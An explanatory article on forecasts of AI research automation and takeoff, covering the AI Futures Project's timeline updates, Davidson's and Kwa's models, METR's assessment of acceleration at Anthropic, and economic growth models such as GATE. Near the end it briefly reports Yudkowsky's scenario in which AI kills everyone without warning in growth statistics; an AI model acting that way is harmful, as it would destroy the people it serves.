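The doubling time also depends heavily on estimates from Anthropic's staff. Their estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution grew from 0.25 to 3, or about one doubling every two months. The later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

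The two surveys were also quite different. The earlier figure is a median from people selected as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo argues that even if employees exaggerate, the growth rate is sound unless they now exaggerate much more than before. He still chose the slower doubling time of five months, in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have given a result of 15 months instead of 21.

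In the full model, AI's contribution doubles faster as the AC approaches, and AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The model also allows for changes in the growth of chips and staff.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the AC, which made him somewhat more confident. But each method sets a single requirement inside the same model, and the same people chose the inputs. These forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may still have favored values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple version's results before he settled on his inputs for uplift.

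### The forecasts from 2025 to 2026

These are the median dates that the two longest-serving forecasters gave for automated coding:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first change was larger than the difference between the dates, because the December dates are later even though they are for an easier milestone, the AC. The project attributes about two years of the change in its model to a lower estimate of how much AI helps research before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that improvements would not get harder to find, and a programming error exaggerated the benefit.

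The title of *AI 2027* refers to a year its authors considered one of the most likely single years, but their median forecasts were later because they thought AI could also take much longer. Some newspapers treated 2027 as a failed prediction, and several articles exaggerated the change in the forecast by comparing the old most likely year with the new median.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the forecasts earlier again. After METR tested newer models, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an AC from three years to one. He and Lifland both moved their median forecasts for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

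The August medians come from wide distributions. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029. The forecasters also stated for the first time that they were assuming AI development would go as fast as technically possible, without government intervention. Only some of them had assumed this before, so the August dates are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had compared real progress with the scenario. At the updated estimate of 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, which is similar to Kokotajlo's date.

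In November the project changed its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the SAR to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate.

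The headline milestone also changed from the AC to the SAR, which requires research taste as well as automated coding. The November forecast of 2027 was for the SAR, while Kokotajlo's August median of November 2027 was for the AC. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that the SAR would arrive before 2029, so the SAR forecast moved earlier even though the two headline dates are similar.

The new forecast draws on several methods:

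| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that researchers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
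| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date is the earliest and the hardest to interpret, because it comes from a small and unusual group of runs. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which were the most favorable to rapid progress, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. When the forecasters also required those runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date became later. They tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, so it's unclear how far to trust its predictions of what happens next.

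The other methods don't have this problem, but several of them depend on information from Anthropic, including its employees' estimates. If Anthropic is unusual or its staff are too optimistic, the dates could all be wrong in the same direction. Most of the methods also leave out further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

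The November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but the same model can estimate the effect of one. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay to TED-AI is longer because more generations of AI have to wait before helping to build the next. In the model, Anthropic's own six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, while other research at the company continued. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

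## Can AI research speed up before it is fully automated?

AI can speed up research long before it can do all the work, because people can leave some tasks to AI and spend more time on the rest. In Davidson's simulations, this early help more than halves the length of takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, this help affects how soon automated coding arrives. By late 2026, there was also evidence of a speedup from inside Anthropic, where progress seemed to be about twice as fast as before.

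### What partial automation adds

Suppose 100 researchers spread their time evenly over ten tasks, and AI takes over five of them. The researchers can now put twice as much time into each of the other five. If AI also doubles the output of its own five tasks, the whole team gets twice as much done. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of at least

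1 / (1 − x).

This is a minimum because it assumes that AI only keeps pace with the people. In Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's model, a task counts as automated only if AI keeps pace.

A company might also run so many copies of an AI that output on the automated tasks is practically unlimited. The gain then depends on how well tasks substitute for one another. In a CES model, a number called ρ (rho) describes this, and total output is

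(average of each task's output^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The largest possible gain follows in three steps:

1. Davidson's ρ is negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated tasks add nothing to the average.
2. People still do a share 1 − x of the tasks, with 1/(1 − x) times as much output on each. The average is therefore (1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ.
3. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

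Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)^3.

| Share of tasks AI does | Minimum gain, 1/(1 − x) | Maximum gain, 1/(1 − x)^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The minimum gain doubles each time AI halves the work left for people, as when the automated share rises from zero to 50%, from 50% to 75%, or from 98% to 99%.

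The gap between the two columns also widens as AI takes over more of the work. At 75%, the maximum is 16 times the minimum. Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence for ρ. He expects companies to run very many AI researchers once investors see what AI is worth, using up to about a fifth of the world's computing power for work on software. That would put the gain well above the minimum.

Both formulas leave out machinery and the computing power that experiments need, which would limit research even if AI labor were unlimited. They also give only the immediate gain, which shrinks over time because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Davidson thinks the formulas are roughly right if the effective FLOP gap is very narrow, but may greatly overstate progress if it is wide. The Full Takeoff Model corrects for this overstatement.

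### Why takeoff becomes 2.5 times shorter

The minimum formula gives the same speeds as Davidson's short calculation of why AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. To see where the time is saved, spread the 12 years that his best-guess takeoff lasts without AI's help evenly over the tasks, so that AI needs 1.5 years to learn each further 10%. With AI's help, the times are as follows:

| Share of tasks AI does | Time without AI's help | Time with AI's help |
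|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 4.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 50% to 75% | 3.75 years | 1.4 years |
| 75% to 100% | 3.75 years | 0.5 years |
| Whole takeoff | 12 years | 4.8 years |

More than half of this takeoff passes before AI can do half of the tasks, and automating the last quarter takes only six months. AI's help shortens the time from the 50% point onward fourfold, compared with 2.5-fold for the whole takeoff.

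The total of 4.8 years is closer to the five years in the simulations than one would expect from such a simple calculation. The calculation ignores the rising difficulty of research, which would slow progress, and the extra output from running many copies of an AI, which would speed it up.

### A model in which AI never does everything

Davidson's fastest progress comes just before AI can do every task, so his results may depend on AI reaching that point. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa assumes that AI never automates every task. His February 2026 model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and he deliberately made several of its assumptions cautious.

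It calculates how fast research goes from labor and computing power:

research speed = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks that AI does, and C is computing power. The term L / (1 − f) is the same minimum that Davidson uses. Researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and extra AI output on the other tasks adds nothing. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research speeds up when labor and computing power increase.

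Research then improves software, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If S is the efficiency of the software,

growth rate of S = research speed / S^β.

Better software and more chips raise effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI does half of the tasks, and v measures how readily greater capability turns into automation. With Kwa's values, effective compute has to grow by a factor of about 4.5 to 67 to raise the share of tasks AI does from 50% to 73%. Further increases by the same factor raise the share to 88%, 95%, 98% and then just over 99%, but no amount of effective compute raises it to 100%.

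Kwa assumed that AI was doing between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year. Under these assumptions, the median date for 99% automation is 2032, and research output by 2035 is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

Automation itself accounts for surprisingly little of that increase. When AI does 99% of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much labor into each remaining task. But if α is 0.25, a value within Kwa's range, research speeds up by only

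100^0.25 ≈ 3.2 times.

Most of the remainder comes from chips. Kwa has computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. The number of human researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. If ζ is 0.65, also within Kwa's range, the increase from January 2026 to January 2035 is roughly this:

| Source of the increase | Growth in the input | Effect on research speed |
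|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1,000 times | 90 times |
| Number of human researchers | 14 times | 1.9 times |
| 99% automation, compared with none | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| All three together | | about 550 times |

The true total is slightly lower because AI was already doing some of the work in January 2026, but automation beyond 99% would raise it.

In Kwa's model, almost all of the 550-fold increase in research goes into keeping up with the rising difficulty of finding software improvements. In most of the simulations, software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Over nine years, that averages between about twofold and sixfold a year, compared with fivefold at the start. (Kwa also gives an upper figure of 100 million, which would be nearly eightfold a year.) The model therefore predicts extremely powerful AI by 2035 without predicting that software progress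 will be much faster than in 2026.

Kwa's model is therefore a useful check on the faster forecasts, though its evidence is thin. The inputs are educated guesses, and the project took about 15 hours. Kwa wanted to test the model on past data but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI did so little research before 2025. The results depend most on β and v. If β is 0.9, the date for 99% automation moves to 2034, and it moves past 2036 only if both β and v have unfavorable values.

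Kwa's model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it estimates when research will be mostly automated but not how long AI then takes to reach superintelligence. If AI develops much better research taste than people, takeoff could be faster than the model implies.

### Why a speed-up can fade

The research team in the earlier example has to double in size every year just to keep doubling software efficiency once a year. Suppose AI makes everyone on the team twice as productive and never gets any better.

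| Year | Doublings of software without AI | Doublings of software with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 1 | 1 |
| 1st year of help | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2nd year | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3rd year | 1 | 1.125 |

The team is still twice as productive in the third year, but the pace of progress has nearly returned to normal. AI adds only one extra doubling in total. AI's help has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace, and it has to grow even faster for progress to keep accelerating.

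The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* did not include this effect, so in that model, AI that doubled research productivity also permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The AI Futures Project corrected this in its new model.

The project also greatly lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it reaches the superhuman coder level. In the old model, AI halfway to the superhuman coder in orders of magnitude of effective compute was also halfway to its research speedup on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder would make research nine times as fast, AI at the halfway point would make it three times as fast. About half of the reduction came from fixing a programming error, and the other half came from more pessimistic interpolation between present AI and the superhuman coder.

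Together, these changes delayed the model's predicted date for a superhuman coder by about two years. With Lifland's central values, the total delay was five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. New estimates of other inputs, slower growth in chips and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need each added about one year.

At first the evidence supported the lower estimate. When the forecasters graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, they put AI's uplift at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. But in November Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Leaving rising difficulty out of the old model was still a mistake, but the new model may have been wrong about how quickly AI's help would grow.

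### What METR found at Anthropic

The change of view came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

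METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it says that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR team shared this conclusion.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thinks most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

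The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

METR also tried to work out the cause. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Dividing a doubling in that proportion gives

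2^0.8 ≈ 1.7,

the same as the AI Futures Project's figure. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own employees did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and, according to METR, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

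The redacted parts include some of what matters most to takeoff models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI causes most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

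Anthropic had reached a similar but slightly lower figure in August. In its public risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold.

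The policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic's progress already meets this definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company can reach such a threshold while people still do much of the research.

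### How much faster are the researchers?

For AI to double the pace of progress, it has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates how much in three steps:

1. Effective compute depends on training compute as well as software. If the growth of training compute stays the same, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
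2. Better software takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the labor uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the faster pace, the uplift needed is higher, perhaps about 10.

An uplift of 10 means that people work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Cotra stresses that this is worth much more than having ten times as many employees, because they would get in one another's way.

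The second step is the most sensitive. It gives labor an exponent of 0.5, while Kwa's values are mostly below 0.3. With an exponent of 0.25, the uplift needed at the second step would be

2^4 = 16 to 3^4 = 81

instead of 4 to 9. If Kwa is right about the exponent, then either Anthropic's researchers are far more productive than even Cotra supposes, or AI is causing less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

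Anthropic's estimates of automation don't settle the question. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate. If Claude had fully automated 26% of the tasks and done nothing else, the formulas for partial automation would give an uplift of between

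1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 and 1 / 0.74^3 ≈ 2.5.

Both are far below 10. But Claude also assists with work that people lead, in addition to the work it leads itself. Under Kwa's cautious formula, an uplift of 10 would require AI to take over the equivalent of 90% of the tasks.

### Surveys, experiments and finished software

Employees' estimates are much closer to Cotra's figure. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

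The more formal surveys have problems too. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, question wording and limited answer options. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

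METR is skeptical of such surveys partly because of its own experiments. In a randomized trial, it found that AI models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, and that the developers tended to overestimate how much AI was helping them. The follow-up with newer models, which gave the uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, found that AI sped developers up.

Some developers were reluctant to take part in the follow-up, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), others withheld the tasks that would have benefited most from AI. Many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task takes. METR therefore considers this kind of trial unreliable for current AI, although it is the only method discussed here that directly compares work with and without AI.

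These results don't necessarily conflict with the Slack polls, because the trials tested open-source developers with the AI available by early 2026, while the October polls were about an unreleased model at the company that built it. But the first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI is making them faster or slower. An estimate of 12 could be several times too high, and the real speedup would still be much larger than in the trials.

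Research on software production suggests another reason for caution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their work in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Bottlenecks could explain most of that gap. If coding makes up 36% of the work in a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases speed up by a factor of

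1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3.

Some of the extra code may also have been of little use, and AI research has bottlenecks other than coding. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. METR's measure, the capability of the finished models, is therefore a better guide to the pace of progress than the amount of code written.

### Will the acceleration continue?

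METR's estimate compares the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate after. It shows that progress became faster, but not whether it is still getting faster. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 20. The larger rise might come from one unusually good model, after which growth would return to 10 points a year. It might also be a lasting change to 20 points a year, or the first step toward 40.

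In the spring, a single good model could plausibly have explained the apparent acceleration. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the benchmark evidence depended heavily on Claude Mythos Preview. That model might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. By November, METR had data on newer unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more likely, and it had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

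A lasting increase in the pace of AI progress could still be a one-time jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and again attributed it to reasoning models.

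A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress even when AI does very little of the research. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the doubling at Anthropic comes on top of most of that earlier increase. If another new method caused the later doubling, there would be no particular reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

METR's judgment that AI now causes most of the acceleration matters because AI's contribution can grow as AI improves. To check its model, the AI Futures Project used AI-driven acceleration factors of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. If those figures are right, AI's contribution more than tripled in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. Cotra points out that simply extrapolating this kind of growth leads to superintelligence within a year. But two uncertain estimates are not enough to establish a trend, and the second depends on evidence that isn't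 public.

Expectations had also been much lower. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders were surprised partly because they could see only released models, and those were consistent with a single jump in capability followed by growth at the old rate.

Whether the acceleration continues depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks and on how fast research gets harder, which r measures once AI does all the work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In October 2026, AI was still mainly helping people do research, although Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

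## Can economic growth surge before AI can do all work?

Faster AI research does not necessarily lead to faster economic growth. METR found a doubled pace for one company's models, while GDP also includes housing, haircuts and hospital care. Economic growth could therefore surge well before AI can do all work, or stay at its usual rate for years after that.

Epoch AI's *GATE* ("Growth and AI Transition Endogenous") is a 2025 simulation of how AI automation would affect world output.

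### How GATE produces a surge

GATE runs in a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute.
2. Training uses some of this compute and widens the range of tasks that AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers" who do those tasks.
3. Digital and human workers, together with buildings and machinery, produce the world's output.
4. People consume part of the output and invest the rest, some of it in AI.

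Full automation in GATE means that AI can do every economically useful task, including physical ones. This is a broader threshold than Davidson's AGI, which excludes physical labor. But GATE does not model robots. It assumes that once training runs are large enough, digital workers can do physical tasks such as laying pipes. By default, full automation takes 10^36.5 FLOP, only about three times Davidson's 10^36 for cognitive tasks. The real difference is larger because GATE's figure is based on 2025 algorithms and Davidson's on 2020 ones. Neither figure is based on evidence about robots.

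AI starts with about 10% of tasks. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the share begins to rise at around 10^30.5 FLOP, about six orders of magnitude below the level for full automation. Each further order of magnitude adds about 15 percentage points.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report how fast the world economy grows at different stages. They also run a version of their model with three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot move to new tasks.

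| Version of GATE | Share of tasks AI can do | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | can exceed 20% a year |
| Default | 50% to 70% | exceeds 30% a year |
| With the three obstacles | 40% | 12% a year |
| With the three obstacles | about 100% | exceeds 30% a year |

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so even the version with obstacles has a surge long before full automation.

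A rough calculation with GATE's default values shows how this can happen. Suppose AI provides practically unlimited labor for the tasks it can do, people move to the other tasks, and the stock of machinery stays the same. If AI's share of tasks rises from 10% to 30%, output increases by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.7)^1.65 ≈ 1.5.

The exponent comes from the formula for the largest gain from partial automation, adjusted for labor's 65% weight in GATE's production. Output grows by about 23% a year if the change takes two years, but only about 4% a year if it takes ten. So the growth rate that goes with 30% automation depends heavily on how quickly AI reaches that level.

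In GATE's default run, AI advances very quickly because investment is enormous. A single planner makes all the decisions and knows from the start that AI will eventually automate everything. Since the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, the run's first year. Actual investment that year was far lower. In the run, the economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

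### What reviewers thought of GATE

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading about GATE hardly changed their minds. Benzell argued that even if AGI arrived immediately, it could take over perhaps only a quarter of all work without new equipment, and there would be no time to build robots for the rest.

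They also struggled to make the model produce a future without a surge. Even with the most pessimistic settings in the public version, Benzell got 10% growth in 2030. The range of settings may be too narrow, which weakens the argument that a surge must be likely because it appears under so many assumptions.

Benzell's main complaint was about saving. In GATE, an imaginary household that represents everyone decides how much to save. Real people who expected AI to make them rich might save less, which would leave less money for chips and machinery. Governments can also change national saving by running large deficits. Benzell would rather let users set the saving rate.

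In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called GATE an impressive achievement and expected its treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark. But he criticized it for using one fixed number to describe how well human and AI labor complement each other. AI might first make experienced professionals more valuable by doing their routine tasks, and later supervise or replace them. Golub thought such a change could alter the model's main results. He also wanted a fuller discussion of new tasks that might appear during automation, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs.

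Other criticisms suggest that GATE is too cautious. Benzell and Fradkin pointed out that AI in the model never invents anything outside AI, so a factory's other technology stays the same while AI replaces its workers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher but not an economist, thought that GATE in effect leaves out superhuman performance. Its most aggressive preset produced a much slower takeoff than the one he considered most likely.

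### Christiano's doubling test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which predates GATE, defines takeoff by economic growth. It calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expects a similar pattern earlier, with output doubling over eight years before it doubles within two.

A four-year doubling means average growth of 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth in modern history. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before the transformative AI itself. AI that could raise growth to 50% a year would then arrive some years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

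A comment on the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how abrupt this could be. Suppose AI can do the same work as people, so that their outputs simply add up, and AI's output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, total output changes as follows:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
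| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output very nearly doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in the fifth year, so this is barely a slow takeoff. If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff would be fast.

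The test isn't defined in terms of AGI. But if output can double in a year only once AGI exists, a slow takeoff requires weaker AI to double the world economy first, adding around $110 trillion to annual output. Davidson's 20% starting point corresponds to only about $10 trillion a year, so takeoff by his measure could be well under way before any sign of a four-year doubling.

Past growth has nearly always satisfied a version of this test. Before world output doubled in some number of years, it had already doubled in a period four times as long. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the only exceptions came before 3000 BC. The estimates for that period are very rough, though, and the pattern might not hold for a technology that can do the work of people.

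Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, expects that takeoff would not show up in growth figures at all. In his main scenario, the economy grows at around 5% a year until AI kills everyone. No one-year doubling or other warning would appear in the statistics beforehand.

### Why the remaining tasks could hold growth down

The example in Christiano's test adds AI output to human output, which overstates AI's effect because, in practice, the tasks that AI cannot do are a bottleneck. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, with $50 going to tasks that AI can do and $50 to tasks that it cannot. If AI makes its half 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls to $50.50. The human tasks now account for 99% of the cost, and making the AI tasks another 100 times cheaper would save less than 50 cents.

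Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who explained why services such as live music keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Because of this effect, a technology can improve enormously and still add little to GDP. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software might make the country only about 2% richer.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts these "weak links" into a growth model based on US history. Jones and Tonetti find that the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do, rather than from improving the machines used for already automated tasks.

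They nevertheless forecast a slow acceleration. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a much more aggressive scenario, the entire economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, and incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy could do this, but the result shows that growth in the model keeps accelerating. Growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

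Economic growth can surge before AI can do all work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, two decades before growth explodes. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by 2040, because automation may happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

GATE also has weak links, because its default settings make tasks fairly poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6. In an example from its documentation, which uses slightly different settings, unlimited labor on a third of all tasks multiplies the total output of labor by 2.25, even if no one changes jobs. That is consistent with a 2% gain from free software, because a third of all labor is a much larger part of the economy than software is. Much of the difference between the two models is therefore in how fast AI takes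 over tasks, and less in whether the remaining tasks matter.

Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a growth surge in GATE. They also warn that a modeler who keeps adding obstacles until growth looks normal may be building that result into the model. However, they test bottlenecks by making all tasks equally hard to substitute. As Benzell and Fradkin point out, a few tasks with no good substitute could hold back the economy even if most tasks substitute for one another fairly easily.

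Davidson used to be more worried about weak links. He now thinks that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the last 10% would follow fairly soon. This is a good argument for tasks that AI isn't yet capable enough to do, but it doesn't apply when the obstacle is a shortage of equipment, a law that requires a human judge, or customers who want a human nurse.

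Some other models also give high growth under full automation. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of notes on such forecasts, describes simulations in which full automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18% a year. But experts can disagree about growth even when they consider the same scenario. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI that automates the vast majority of tasks, one participant gave explosive growth a 65% chance and the other gave it 10% to 20%.

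### How much could output rise without new machinery?

Even unlimited cognitive labor needs equipment. A million engineers could redesign a factory, but they could not double its output overnight if every machine was already running. Davidson's model has a fourfold cap on output for this reason.

Davidson has also put the cap at about sixfold. It depends on how much of output the model attributes to equipment. With his usual assumption about substitution (ρ = −0.5), the caps for shares of 50% and 40% are

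1 / 0.5² = 4 and 1 / 0.4² ≈ 6.

GATE has no such cap. If effective labor increases a hundredfold while machinery stays the same, output increases by

100^0.65 ≈ 20 times.

GATE makes it much easier to replace machinery with labor, and this assumption matters more as AI labor becomes abundant. It helps explain why growth in GATE can be so rapid, but it is questionable for work such as mining or construction.

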